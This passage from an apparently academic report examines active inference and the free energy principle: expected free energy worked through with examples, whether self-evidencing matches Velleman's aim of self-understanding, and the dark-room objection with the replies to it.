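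Changing her belief can't take free energy below 1.77 nats, because that is the surprisal of the growl. It only closes the gap between the two, which is why theorists say that perception tightens the bound. To lower the surprisal itself, she needs a different observation. If she eats and her stomach stays quiet, the model gives the quiet a probability of 0.83 and a surprisal of only 0.19 nats. (For simplicity, this assumes that the model starts from the same 0.9 each time and doesn't carry the woman's revised belief forward.)

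Eating lowers surprisal only because the model makes being fed more probable than being hungry. If the model had instead given hunger a probability of 0.9, a growl would have had a surprisal of 0.31 nats and quiet 1.31 nats, so staying hungry would have kept her surprisal lower than eating. To get sensible behaviour, Da Costa and colleagues give the agent's model what they call an optimism bias, which makes the sensations the agent prefers more probable. These prior preferences serve as the agent's goals.

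The woman could also reach 0.19 nats by taking a pill that silenced her stomach without feeding her. If she can observe only growls, the calculation doesn't favour the sandwich over the pill. If her model also covered faintness and low blood sugar, the pill would lower surprisal less, because a fed woman would be unlikely to feel faint. So whether low surprisal keeps an agent alive depends on how much of the agent's condition its model covers.

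The theory also needs to explain how a prediction could move a hand towards a sandwich. Pezzulo and colleagues describe the motor system as predicting what the body would feel if the arm were already reaching, whereas the conventional view is that the brain works out motor commands and sends them to the muscles. The prediction doesn't match what the body actually feels, and reflexes remove the mismatch by moving the arm. For the arm to move, the brain can't put much weight on the signals that the arm is still at rest, or it would correct the prediction and the arm would stay where it was. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that the brain could regulate the inside of the body in the same way, by predicting a certain temperature and leaving reflexes to bring it about.

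### How an agent chooses a plan

Free energy depends on an observation that has already arrived, but a plan's consequences lie in the future. Active inference therefore scores plans by their expected free energy:

G = D_KL[q(o|plan) || p(o)] + E[H(p(o|s))]

Here q(o|plan) gives the probability of each observation if the agent follows the plan, and p(o) now gives the observations the agent prefers. The divergence between them is called risk, and it is high when a plan would probably lead to observations the agent doesn't want. H stands for entropy, which is average surprisal. It measures how unpredictable the observations would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. A fuel gauge whose needle jumps about has high entropy in this sense, however much petrol is in the tank. E means that the agent averages this entropy over the states the plan might lead to, and the result is called ambiguity.

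Suppose the woman has just heard her stomach growl and thinks there is a 0.47 chance that she is hungry. She can eat, which would certainly leave her fed, or keep working, which would leave the probability of hunger unchanged. Suppose also that her preferences match her model's usual predictions, which are a growl 17% of the time and quiet 83%.

| Plan | Chance of another growl | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy (nats) |
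|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.325 | 0.345 |
| Keep working | 0.43 | 0.184 | 0.408 | 0.592 |

Eating has the lower score, which makes it the more likely choice but not a certain one. In the version that van Oostrum and colleagues present, the agent gives each plan a weight of e to the power of −G, then chooses at random in proportion to the weights. The woman would eat with a probability of about 56%. If she preferred a quiet stomach more strongly and wanted a growl only 1% of the time, the probability would rise to about 78%. After carrying out the first action in its plan, the agent discards the rest and scores its options again.

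Van Oostrum and colleagues also show another way to calculate G, which is to add the information a plan would provide about hidden states to how well its observations would match the agent's preferences, and then reverse the sign. If the woman kept working, another growl or its absence would help her tell whether she was hungry, and she would gain about 0.28 nats of information on average. She would gain no information from eating, since she would already know that she was fed. Eating still has the lower G because a quiet stomach matches her preferences so much better.

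Information matters more in their own worked example, a T-shaped maze. An agent starts in the centre and has two moves. One arm holds a reward and the other a loss. The agent doesn't know which is which, but it can find out from a cue at a fourth location. It goes to the cue first with a probability of about 0.30, compared with 0.27 for each arm and 0.15 for staying in the centre. If it learns from the cue that the reward is on the right, it is then most likely to go right.

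The agent visits the cue only for the information it offers, not because it foresees that the cue will help it find the reward. A plan such as "go to the cue, then go left" fixes both moves in advance, so it has the same even chance of reward or loss as going left immediately. The agent discovers a use for the information when it plans again. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out this limit of the standard score, which ranks fixed sequences of actions. In an unpredictable setting, a planner also needs to represent how its later actions would depend on what it had observed by then. The article includes a third term in the score, novelty, which favours plans that would teach the agent about the parameters of its own model.

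The symbol p(o) stands for what the model predicts in the formula for free energy, but for what the agent prefers in the formula for expected free energy. Van Oostrum and colleagues use a separate symbol for preferences, which they treat as distinct from the generative model and simply assume the agent has. Da Costa and colleagues instead build preferences into the model's own predictions. The difference matters because if the preferences are part of the model, an agent that pursues them really is avoiding observations that are improbable under its model. If they are separate, it is avoiding observations that it would dislike, and calling these "surprising" adds little.

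*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) explains that free energy is a bound on surprisal but expected free energy (G) isn't, so a low G doesn't limit the surprisal of what happens next. Da Costa and colleagues argue that an agent with a low G still avoids surprisal on average, because it tends to bring about the outcomes it prefers and its model gives those outcomes a high probability. This argument works only if the agent's preferences are part of its model.

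Theorists can nevertheless describe perception, learning and action as the minimisation of a single free energy. They treat the agent's own plan as one more unknown for it to infer, and they give plans with a lower G a higher prior probability. In effect, the agent predicts that it will follow a good plan and then acts as predicted. Van Oostrum and colleagues note that "prior" may be the wrong word, because G depends on what the agent has already observed. This resembles Velleman's view of an intention as an expectation that helps to make itself true, although the comparison is again a reconstruction. Hohwy calls this kind of decision-making "inference to the best decision". In the abstract of his talk *Self-evidencing agents* (2026), he describes both perception and decision-making as abductive, which means that they work by finding the best available explanation.

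### The principle and the theories that evidence can test

This arithmetic doesn't show that any brain calculates free energy. Da Costa and colleagues distinguish active inference as a principle from active inference as a process theory. The principle follows from two assumptions about a system. The first is that it persists, meaning that it returns to a characteristic range of states after a disturbance. The second is that it has a boundary, such as the skin, through which all influences between inside and outside pass. Given these assumptions, they argue, one can describe what goes on inside the system as inference about what lies outside it. A process theory is a hypothesis about which computations and biological mechanisms carry out that inference in a brain.

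Hohwy takes the a priori "high road", on which the free energy principle resembles the principle of least action, from which physicists derive equations of motion. On this view, the free energy principle may or may not apply to a system under a given description, but observations can't make it more or less probable. Ramstead (2024), in *The Free Energy Principle*, likewise calls it a mathematical principle about how things change over time. For Hohwy, evidence becomes relevant when someone uses the principle to build a theory of a particular kind of brain, body or machine.

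Predictive coding is the best-known theory of this kind. It proposes that predictions travel down through the levels of the cerebral cortex while errors travel up, and that each level tries to cancel the errors it receives. Da Costa and colleagues set out another theory for choices between separate options, in which each possible state of the world has its own population of neurons. Their average membrane voltage changes with prediction error, and their firing rate represents that state's probability. Simulations of this kind have reproduced several responses that neuroscientists record from brains, including mismatch negativity, which occurs when an odd sound interrupts a repetitive series. This is encouraging, but reproducing a known response is a weaker test than predicting one that nobody has looked for. Either theory could be false without affecting the principle.

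Hohwy has changed his emphasis. In 2016 he treated prediction error minimisation as a theory about the brain and wrote that evidence for it was mounting. In the 2026 book he relies mainly on the a priori case, and says the signs for the process theories are promising but "the empirical jury is still out". An experiment that found no error signals in the cortex would count against the theory he defended in 2016, but not against the principle he defends now.

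Researchers have disagreed about what sort of claim the principle makes. Colombo and Wright (2018) note in *First principles in the life sciences* that it has been called a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law and an imperative. These are very different, since a natural law could turn out to be false and an agent could disobey an imperative. Other critics doubt that the principle captures what is special about living things. According to New Books Network's summary of *A Drive to Survive* (2025), the philosopher Kathryn Nave argues that minimising free energy does not adequately explain living organisms.

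The status of the free energy principle matters for any comparison with Velleman, because the aim he describes must actually move the agent. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* says that systems of the relevant kind will "look as if" they are minimising risk and resolving ambiguity. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl also looks as if it is trying to get there. To show that people have anything like Velleman's aim, one would need a process theory that identifies the expectations at work in them, and evidence that those expectations affect what they do.

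## Whether staying predictable is the same as understanding oneself

Suppose that people's expectations do shape what they do, as active inference requires. It would take a further argument to show that acting on one's expectations amounts to making sense to oneself. No author seems to have set that argument out, but one can assemble it from things that Hohwy, Friston and Velleman have each said:

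1. Agents act so as to keep their surprisal low over the long run.
2. An agent's own behaviour is among the causes of what it senses, so it has to model itself.
3. It therefore tends to act as its self-model predicts.
4. To act as one's self-model predicts is to make sense to oneself.
5. So an agent that keeps its surprisal low is pursuing Velleman's aim.

Some work argues along similar lines. *Of Rats and Men II* uses the free energy principle to argue that acting for reasons isn't unique to humans, and *The Game of Self* (2026) treats a person's identity as a matter of active inference. But the five steps and the tests of them below are this report's reconstruction.

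### Why an agent would model itself

The first premise is active inference, provided that the agent's preferences are part of its model. The second starts from the example of a woman walking through a door. Her view changes because she moved, and she would predict badly if she couldn't tell this from a change in the room.

Hohwy and Michael, in *Why should any body have a self?*, extend the point from movement to character by proposing that the self is an inferred model of the hidden internal causes of the agent's behaviour. Schlicht and Venter (2019) report in *Getting the World Right* that these causes include character traits, biases, beliefs, desires and intentions, which interact with one another and with the surroundings. For example, fear combined with hunger leads to different sensations from fear combined with pain, and the presence of a tiger also makes a difference. Hohwy adds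 in *Conscious self-evidencing* that people infer these causes from patterns in their own behaviour, rather than observing them directly, and so surprise themselves less in the long run.

The two theories come closest here. "Running away because I'm afraid of that tiger" is just the kind of description that self-understanding requires on Velleman's account. Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, quotes Hohwy and Michael's comparison of the self-model to a narrative that answers what kind of agent one is, which is close to Velleman's own view.

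Predictive-processing theorists disagree about whether the self-model describes anything real. Hohwy and Michael identify the self with the hidden causes, which makes it as real as any other cause. According to the *Symposium on Letheby and Gerrans*, Letheby and Gerrans think that the model posits a single, unchanging self and that no such self exists. The second premise holds either way, because a model can predict well even if something it posits doesn't exist. But if Letheby and Gerrans are right, someone who relied on that posit to make sense to herself would have misunderstood herself.

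### Foreseen but baffling

The argument depends on the fourth premise, and it is easy to find counterexamples to it. For example, a man has given up smoking several times and has nearly always started again on the third Friday. This time he thinks there is a 90% chance that he will buy a packet that day, and he does. The purchase has a surprisal of only 0.15 bits, yet he has no idea why he did it. He hadn't felt tempted, and he had been enjoying his morning runs.

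A tic is a more extreme case. A woman who feels her tic coming can predict it very accurately, but she has no reason for it, and Velleman wouldn't count it as an action. A defender of the argument could answer that her prediction isn't why she twitches, whereas the third premise concerns what people do because their self-models predict it. That seems right, but it is an awkward answer for an active-inference theorist, who holds that all bodily movement happens when reflexes fulfil a prediction. The theorist would have to separate the predictions of the woman's self-model from others lower down in her motor system.

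The opposite case is an act that nobody foresaw but that makes sense. A timid clerk who hasn't raised his voice in eleven years at the firm shouts at his manager for mocking a trainee. An hour earlier, he would have put the chance of this at 1%, a surprisal of 6.6 bits. But he immediately understands why he shouted. He likes the trainee, and the manager was being cruel.

A better reply for the defender is that the clerk had decided to shout before he opened his mouth, so the shout was no longer improbable. The same is true of the man at the kitchen counter once he remembers the scissors, and Velleman agrees that agents know what they will do by settling on it. But if a decision is enough to lower surprisal, then sensible and senseless acts are equally predictable once people have formed their intentions. Someone who decides to tip a full pot of coffee down the sink can predict the next few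 seconds just as well as someone who decides to pour a cup. The two acts differ in whether the intention fits the person's motives, so the defender has to find a role for motives elsewhere in the self-model.

### Why good prediction tends to need explanation

In new situations, a person can rely on a model that explains what she does, but not on one that merely lists what she does.

Suppose a woman has turned down coffee after dinner, left a party at ten, refused a night flight and rejected a hotel room above a bar. She could model these as four unrelated choices, each as uncertain as the toss of a coin. The probability of all four would then be 1/16, which is a surprisal of 4 bits. Or she could model them as effects of one hidden cause. Say she gives herself an even chance of being someone who needs to protect her sleep. If she is, she makes each choice with a probability of 0.9, and if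 she isn't, with a probability of 0.1. The probability of all four is now

(0.5 × 0.9⁴) + (0.5 × 0.1⁴) = 0.328

and the surprisal is 1.6 bits. The four choices also make her practically certain that she is protecting her sleep. When a friend suggests camping beside a motorway, she expects to refuse with a probability of 0.9. The coin-toss model still gives her 0.5. So the better predictor is also the one that tells her why she keeps saying no.

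Predictive-processing theorists have general reasons to expect this. Friston points out in *The Physics of 'As If'* that an agent gathering evidence for its model may also be simplifying it, since complexity counts against a model. Hohwy argues that agents with a long time horizon should choose simpler models, though not too simple, because elaborate models fit the noise in past data and make more errors later.

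Suppose the smoker's real trigger is a phone call from his brother, who happens to ring on that Friday. His tally of Fridays has worked so far, but it will fail as soon as the brother changes his day. Not knowing why he does something is a sign that his model lacks a cause, and a model that lacks a cause will eventually make errors. In what Hohwy calls sense-making, people step back from what they are doing and try out different interpretations because they suspect that hidden causes are about to upset their grasp of the situation. He contrasts this with flow, in which people are absorbed in a task and the world isn't changing in ways they can't see. The smoker is no longer in something like flow and is trying to make sense of things.

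This reply explains why an agent that cared only about prediction would usually end up with explanations, and why someone who knows that he is opening the fridge but not why is worse off than he seems. But it doesn't establish that the explanations would be of Velleman's kind. The best predictor of a relapse might be the amount of nicotine in the smoker's blood. Hohwy and Michael's hidden causes include low-level bodily states as well as beliefs and desires, and model evidence favours whichever predicts better. Velleman has to distinguish reasons from mere causes like Parkinson's disease, but a self-model built for prediction doesn't need that distinction.

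The two theories also differ on why explanations matter. In predictive processing, explanations are worth having because situations vary. A man whose days are all alike could predict his actions from a tally of what he has done before. If knowing why he opens the fridge would never help him predict anything, he should eventually stop caring. On Velleman's account, people want to understand things even when it doesn't help them predict, so the man should go on wondering. Psychologists could test this difference.

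### Acting against the self-model

The third premise has a separate weakness. In his 2026 book, Hohwy treats the self-model as the part of the agent's model that represents causes within the agent. The "self" in "self-evidencing" refers to the whole model. So an agent keeps surprisal low across everything it senses, and sometimes it can do this best by acting out of character.

Suppose a man who prides himself on never asking for help falls ill on a long walk. Asking a stranger for help is out of character for him and carries 5 bits of surprisal. His fever carries 2 bits for every hour it lasts. If he expects the fever to end quickly with help and to last three hours or more without it, he will keep his total surprisal lower by asking. Afterwards he may revise his view of himself. Hohwy allows for this, since he thinks people can change their self-models through what they do and so shape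 who they are.

One could restore the premise by adding to the self-model. The man also wants to get well, and a self-model that includes this desire should predict that he will ask for help. This is reasonable, and Velleman would agree that the request makes sense. But the prediction then depends largely on expectations about body temperature, which the man may not know he has.

A thought experiment in Bruineberg's *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'* (2017) makes the difficulty more general. Someone is standing under a shower that is far too hot. If his brain worked like a good scientist, it would conclude that the shower is too hot, and any further experiment would confirm this. Instead, it has to treat being scalded as extremely unlikely and get him to turn the tap. Bruineberg calls such a brain a "crooked scientist" because it is biased towards the theory that the person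 is alive and changes the world to keep that theory true. He concludes that finding out what the world is like is at best an aid to reaching a good state.

If that applies to finding out about oneself, then self-understanding is also just a means, whereas Velleman makes it the aim. Velleman's agent is a little crooked too, because he forms an idea of what he is doing and then acts to confirm it. But the two agents protect different theories. The self-evidencing agent in the shower protects something like "I am alive and comfortably warm", while Velleman's agent at the kitchen counter protects "I'm going to the drawer because I want the scissors".

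Bruineberg grants that the need to stay alive determines very little of what people do each day. It doesn't determine how an academic finishes a sentence, and academics skip dinner to finish papers. He suggests that enacting a more or less coherent identity might describe everyday conduct better. An agent who expected above all to have a coherent identity would be quite close to the one Velleman describes. But we would have to discover that people are like this, because it doesn't follow from the fact that they keep themselves in existence.

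How well the third premise holds up also depends on the version of the theory. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that the literature contains two accounts of motivation, which people tend to conflate. In the first, optimistic expectations move the agent to act, as the third premise requires. In the second, agents choose between plans by their expected free energy, and the self-model can simply help forecast where each plan would lead. For example, a woman may stay at home because she forecasts that a party would bore her, without first predicting that she would stay at home.

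### From oil drops to vegans

Friston attributes self-evidencing to every system that keeps returning to the same characteristic states, not just to people. He imagines putting a drop of oil in a cup of water and measuring it every three minutes. He can do this because the drop keeps its shape, whereas a drop of ink would disperse. Friston admits that the oil drop isn't a very interesting process, but it qualifies as self-evidencing even though nobody would say that it makes sense to itself.

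Friston suggests that minds begin when self-evidencing covers the consequences of one's future acts. A virus responds adaptively to what is happening now, while a vegan can simulate what would follow from several possible actions and choose the one with the least surprising outcome. Friston says her model has "temporal thickness", and he reserves the word "agents" for systems with thick models. Evolution doesn't have a mind on this account, even though he regards natural selection as a kind of inference, because it selects among organisms that already exist and not among imagined futures.

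This lets the defender make a better claim, that Velleman's aim is what self-evidencing becomes once a creature can model the consequences of its own acts, rather than self-evidencing as such. Such a creature compares courses of action before it takes one, so it can also do something like pausing at the kitchen counter. But it could foresee the consequences of an act without knowing why it is acting, which is the point Velleman made about the torturer. The vegan, for example, could foresee every result of ordering the lentils and still be unable to say why she wants them.

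Nave, Deane and colleagues (2022), in *Expecting some Action*, think that planning falls short in another way. They argue that choosing the action that will minimise future error is different from being able to step back and inspect one's options. They discuss a patient known as DF, whose brain damage left her with no visual awareness of the size or shape of a slot in front of her. When asked to post a letter through the slot, she does it easily, but she can't show with her hands how wide it is, and she doesn't post the letter on her own initiative. Her visual system guides her hand accurately, so the errors in the movement stay small, but she can't inspect her options for using the slot. A person needs at least that ability to ask what it would make sense to do.

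The second premise may be true only in a thin sense. Wotton (2024), in *The Philosopher and the Beetle*, argues that every agent with a predictive architecture has a self-model. On the standard predictive-processing account, attending means giving more weight to reliable prediction errors. Wotton concludes from these two claims that any such agent that can attend, including a beetle, can explicitly represent itself as an agent. He finds this conclusion surprising enough that he thinks theorists must either accept it or give up one of the assumptions behind it.

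On his account, the beetle has a store of information about its own body that guides actions such as eating. Thoughts of the form "I am a philosopher" require more, possibly language. Velleman's aim requires thoughts of this second kind, since nobody can explain what he is doing unless he can think something about himself. So the identity argument risks using "self-model" in two senses. An agent that must predict its sensations needs a self-model of the kind a beetle has, but acting as a self-model predicts could amount to making sense to oneself only if the model were much richer.

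### Whose aim it is

Wotton also retells a story by the philosopher John Perry. Perry followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack so that he could tell him about the mess. Eventually he realised that he himself was the shopper. Before then, he might have become quite good at predicting where the shopper would go next. He would have been predicting his own behaviour, and behaving as he predicted, without making any sense to himself. To make sense of oneself, one has to take the model to be of oneself, as well as having a model that is in fact of oneself.

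Schlicht and Venter doubt that Hohwy and Michael's self-model can fully account for a person's awareness of herself as the subject who sees and acts. The model represents her as one more object in the world, about which predictions can turn out wrong. But a woman who sees a coffee mug as within reach is also aware of it as within *her* reach, without having to pick herself out as an object. The self-model seems to leave this awareness out. Schlicht and Venter suggest that predictive processing could supply it through representations of what the perceiver can do, which carry information about her without describing her.

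Velleman decided in 2004 that the aim of action must belong to the person and not to some mechanism inside them, so it matters which of the two self-evidencing belongs to. Predictive-processing theorists mostly leave this question open. Hohwy (2020), in *Self-supervision, normativity and the free energy principle*, uses words like "know" and "believe" but says he is agnostic about where the personal level ends and the sub-personal begins. Nave and colleagues stress that "inference" in this literature describes systems with certain dynamics and doesn't mean reasoning from beliefs.

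Friston explains that so many papers on the free energy principle contain the words "as if" because one can describe what neurons do as inference, and at a suitable scale the description is exact. He compares this to treating the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, which is all an astronomer needs to describe its movement. The comparison works against the identity argument, because a description of this kind can be exactly true of a person's brain whether or not the person is trying to understand anything.

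### Whether the aim can fail

An aim sets a standard only if one can fall short of it. Chess players miss checkmates, and people do things they can't make sense of. If self-evidencing is true of everything that exists, it is hard to see how anything could fall short of it.

Hohwy approaches this through an old puzzle about meaning. A creature has always reacted to dogs by inferring "dog", and one day it infers the same thing from a sheep. It seems to have made a mistake, but its concept may have been "dog or sheep" all along, in which case it was right. Everything it has done fits both interpretations. More facts about what causes its reactions won't settle the matter, because a mistake is a difference between what the creature does and what it should do. The same puzzle arises for the body, where something has to make a racing heart a departure from what the agent expects rather than another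 thing it expects.

Hohwy's solution starts from the claim that a self-organising system exists only if it keeps its free energy low. Doing this approximates Bayes' rule, which he takes as a model of correct inference. So, over time, what the system would do comes close to what it should do. Someone might object that "minimise free energy" is another rule, and ask what makes it true that the system is following it. Hohwy answers that, for such a system, following this rule is the same as existing. The system can still make mistakes, such as occasionally taking a sheep for a dog, because its free energy has to fall only on average.

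This provides a standard for particular inferences, but it works less well for a whole life. On Velleman's theory, an agent has to aim at making sense to himself but doesn't have to succeed, so a man could fail to understand himself for forty years and still be acting throughout. On Hohwy's theory, a system has to succeed on average for as long as it exists. If it failed on average, it would no longer exist, so the standard can't be used to criticise an existing system's life as a whole.

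Averaging over time can identify an occasional error, such as the sheep, but not a regular relapse. Suppose the smoker has relapsed regularly for twenty years. The long-run average can't show that this is a mistake, because the relapses are part of the average. Hohwy himself mentions a theorem in decision theory that makes the problem worse. It says that any behaviour can be interpreted as optimal if we attribute suitable prior beliefs to the agent. Active inference combines the agent's costs with its prior beliefs, so an apparent lapse can always be interpreted as a change in what the agent expects. Velleman can count each relapse as a failure, provided that the smoker really can't make sense of what he does.

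It is also unclear whether this is the right kind of standard. Bayes' rule is a standard for what to believe. Hohwy extends his account to plans, so that putting on a coat is correct if it brings the agent closer to the warmth it expects. But this doesn't determine which states agents ought to expect of themselves, and in his 2026 book Hohwy says that value and ethics can't arise from self-evidencing alone. He also denies that systems minimise surprise *in order to* survive, because they would then already have to know that survival was their goal. Bruineberg agrees that the standard must come from biological self-organisation, but he thinks this makes it a standard for doing well, not for representing the world truly. Neither arrives at Velleman's standard, which is whether the agent can explain what he is doing.

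Critics have questioned the scope of the free energy principle. Nave and colleagues note that researchers have applied it to coupled pendulums and to the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates a steam engine, some to support the principle and others to criticise it. In *Is the Brain an Organ for Free Energy Minimisation?* (2022), Daniel Williams argues that if the principle merely redescribes whatever persists, it has no important implications for how brains work, and if it explains how things manage to persist, it isn't true of them by definition. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues make a similar objection to treating a statistical boundary in a scientist's model as a real boundary around an agent. Kathryn Nave raises related doubts about living organisms in her 2025 book. Hohwy says these criticisms haven't swayed him and refers readers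 to published replies.

Hohwy responds to the worry about scope by narrowing the claim. He suggests that self-organising agents differ from mere mechanisms in that they can work out the expected free energy of different plans and choose between them. A machine can't do this if its designer has fixed its repertoire in advance, and a projectile obeys the laws of motion without computing anything. This distinction is close to Friston's between the virus and the vegan, and it seems sensible. But pendulums exist without making plans, so if planners are subject to a norm that pendulums aren't, the norm must come from what it takes to plan and not from what it takes to exist. A constitutivist like Velleman would welcome that conclusion, but he reached it without the free energy principle.

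## The dark-room objection and the replies to it

According to the dark-room objection, agents who act to keep surprisal low could seemingly do so by sitting in a dark, silent room, where they would soon know exactly what was coming next. Yet people don't retreat to such rooms, and most would find even a few hours in one hard to bear. The objection matters for the comparison with Velleman because an aim that people could satisfy by sitting still would explain very little of what they do.

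*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is the best-known version of the debate, written as a conversation between an information theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark).

### Thornton's dilemma

Thornton starts by asking where an agent's probabilities come from, since surprisal depends on them. He imagines arriving to watch a football match and finding all the players running round the edge of the pitch. He could remove his surprise by deciding that he is at an athletics meeting, but he was surprised only because he had assumed he was at a football match. An agent needs some interpretation of the world before anything can surprise it, so a drive to reduce surprise can't explain how the agent got its interpretation.

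If an agent has no interpretation and simply counts how often each sensation occurs, Thornton says, it should block out sensation altogether, or go straight to the nearest dark room and never move again. Letting agents have any interpretation whatever means they no longer have to sit in the dark, but then "agents reduce their surprise" seems true by definition. The theory is therefore either empty or implies that agents will behave "very stupidly indeed".

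Thornton illustrates the first possibility with four robot cameras at a football match. All four minimise surprise, and they differ only in how they assign probabilities. Each picks up a blob of pink in the corner of its picture:

- One assigns probabilities by how light falls on solid objects. It moves about to sharpen the edge of the blob and crashes into a barrier.
- One goes by the statistics of the image itself, finds blobs entirely normal and does nothing.
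- One expects fine texture everywhere, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.
- One understands football, recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

Someone who knew only that the cameras reduce surprise could predict almost nothing about what they would do.

Friston answers that a dark room is unsurprising only to an agent whose model predicts darkness. He separates two quantities that the objection treats as one. The entropy of the sensory input, H(s), depends on the input alone and is very low in a room where nothing changes. Friston's principle concerns H(s|m), the average surprisal of that input under the agent's model m. An agent that expects a rich and changing environment will find the room surprising and leave. Friston says that animals that live in caves evolved to expect such places.

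As for the cameras, Friston argues that only one of the possible models will have the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark objects that many animals share a wood, each adapted to it in its own way, and he isn't sure what it would mean for one of them to be optimal. Friston replies that one could rank them by average surprise. He also accepts that part of his position is a tautology, because dark-room agents "can only exist if they can exist". He compares this to natural selection, where the fit survive and surviving shows that they were fit. But he thinks the free energy principle adds something to the tautology by explaining how organisms avoid surprise. For example, it implies that they have to perceive.

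### How surprising a dark room is

A made-up agent shows how much Friston's reply can do. At each step it sees either darkness or one of four lit scenes. Its model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and each lit scene a probability of 0.2475. Darkness therefore has a surprisal of −ln 0.01, or 4.61 nats, and a lit scene has a surprisal of 1.40 nats. If darkness turns up outside as often as the agent expects, its average surprisal there is

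(0.01 × 4.61) + (0.99 × 1.40) = 1.43 nats per step

In the room it is 4.61 nats at every step, even though the input never varies. Friston is right that this agent should leave.

But the agent's model has stayed the same throughout, whereas brains are supposed to revise their models when predictions fail. Suppose now that the agent learns, and that its initial expectations carry as much weight as 100 observations, one of darkness and 99 of lit scenes. After n steps in the dark, it is as if the agent had seen darkness n + 1 times out of n + 100, so

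surprisal of darkness = −ln((n + 1)/(n + 100))

| Steps already spent in the dark | Surprisal of darkness (nats) | Surprisal of any one lit scene (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.61 | 1.40 |
| 32 | 1.39 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 2.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 3.79 |

After 32 steps, the agent finds darkness less surprising than any of the lit scenes. After 1,000 steps, it finds darkness barely surprising and would find going outside very surprising.

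Looking further ahead doesn't give the agent a reason to avoid the room. Over the first 1,000 steps, its surprisal adds up to about 330 nats in the room and about 1,430 outside, and the room has the lower total after about 90 steps. If the agent instead kept assigning darkness a probability of 1% whatever happened, its surprisal over 1,000 steps in the room would total about 4,600 nats. Friston's reply therefore requires expectations that experience cannot weaken.

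### Expectations that don't wear away

In *The Problems with Prediction*, Sims (2017) argues that agents can't learn all these expectations from their surroundings. Every species in an environment should have the same things to learn from it, but some species seek out the dark and others don't. Some of the expectations must therefore be innate. But if the brain merely represented these alongside its other expectations, it would have no reason not to revise them when they failed. They could instead be part of the body, such as its metabolism, but that would require an explanation of how a metabolism takes part in the brain's calculations.

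Sims thinks the free energy principle offers a solution, because it describes the rest of the body as minimising surprise too. His example is a cyanobacterium, which photosynthesises by day and fixes nitrogen by night because the two processes are chemically incompatible. A roughly 24-hour internal clock regulates them. Light can reset the clock, but the clock runs without it, so the bacterium keeps preparing for daylight even in constant darkness. Friston needs this kind of persistent expectation.

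It is less clear that a clock like this predicts anything. In *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, a blog post about his book *Surfing Uncertainty*, Clark says that these deep-rooted "predictions" seem more like the way skin heals. He prefers to treat them as a backdrop to genuine prediction, along with the animal's shape and the materials it is made of. On Clark's view, people would still leave the dark room, but partly because of how evolution built them and not only because they minimise prediction error.

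Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, used a simulated agent to investigate the paradox. They trace it mainly to a long-standing belief in cognitive science that agents should have accurate models of the world. This fits the arithmetic above, where the agent that learned what its room was like became comfortable there, while one that kept underestimating darkness would have left. It also fits Bruineberg's comparison of the brain to a "crooked scientist", since an agent may need some inaccuracy in its model to stay alive.

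Sims divides the objection into three worries. The first, which he calls the negative problem, is why agents don't avoid stimulation altogether. The positive problem is why they play, explore and take advantage of windfalls. The triviality problem is whether the theory has any content left once its defenders have explained both. Fixed expectations can solve the negative problem but not the positive one, because an agent with such expectations could simply move from a dark room to a dull, well-lit one with regular meals.

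To illustrate the positive problem, Sims quotes Gershman and Daw, who ask whether someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be an improbable state for her. Sims suggests that she would take the ticket because a deeper expectation, of staying fed or acquiring resources, outweighs her experience of poverty. That may be right, but theorists could add a deep expectation for everything people do, which makes the triviality problem hard to avoid.

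### Whether hunger would get anyone out

In 2020 the psychologists Sun and Firestone argued in *The Dark Room Problem* that the usual replies underestimate the objection. Two groups of predictive-processing theorists responded, and Sun and Firestone replied to both.

The most natural reply is that someone in a dark room would get hungry and leave. Sun and Firestone, borrowing from the philosopher Colin Klein, respond that hunger is unpleasant, but a person lying in the dark can predict it: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If agents care only about prediction error, they have no reason to avoid a state they can predict.

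Sims describes a version of the reply that avoids this. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body and expects those of a well-fed body, so hunger counts as an error even in the quietest room. But this depends on learning, as the surprisal of darkness did. In the earlier example, the woman's growling stomach had a high surprisal only because her model made being fed much more probable than being hungry. A model that had kept track of several days without food would have expected the growl. The reply therefore works only if the agent doesn't keep its expectations up to date, and Klein is right about agents that do.

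Sun and Firestone consider what an unrevisable prediction could be. "I won't die of thirst" is too vague to guide anyone. "I drink water when I'm thirsty" is more useful, but people give it up when the water is unsafe or when they are on a religious fast or hunger strike. A theorist could add these cases as exceptions, but nobody is born knowing about religious fasts, and a prediction with enough exceptions just describes what people do.

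Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark have a good answer to the case of the hunger striker in *Controlled Optimism*. The brain gives its expectations different degrees of precision, which is roughly the confidence it places in them. Someone on hunger strike still expects to be fed, but for a while her political expectations have higher precision. An expectation can therefore resist evidence and still be outweighed by another expectation. This also explains why people on hunger strike still feel hungry.

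### Curiosity and the long run

Hunger might make people leave the dark room only to get food. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues offer a reason to explore further. They accept that leaving the room increases prediction error for a while, but argue that agents minimise it over the long term and so need to learn about their surroundings. Agents that choose plans by expected free energy do this automatically, because plans score better when they are expected to provide information.

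Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, ask how long the long term is. It could be a day, a lifetime or the whole history of the species, and a theorist who could choose the period after seeing the behaviour could explain almost anything an agent did. Leaving the room may not be the better choice even over a long period. In the worked example, the room had the lower total surprisal for any stay of more than about 90 steps. An agent outside might also learn, for instance if the four scenes always came in the same order, and its surprisal would then fall towards zero. But the surprisal of the agent in the room would also fall towards zero, without any need to explore.

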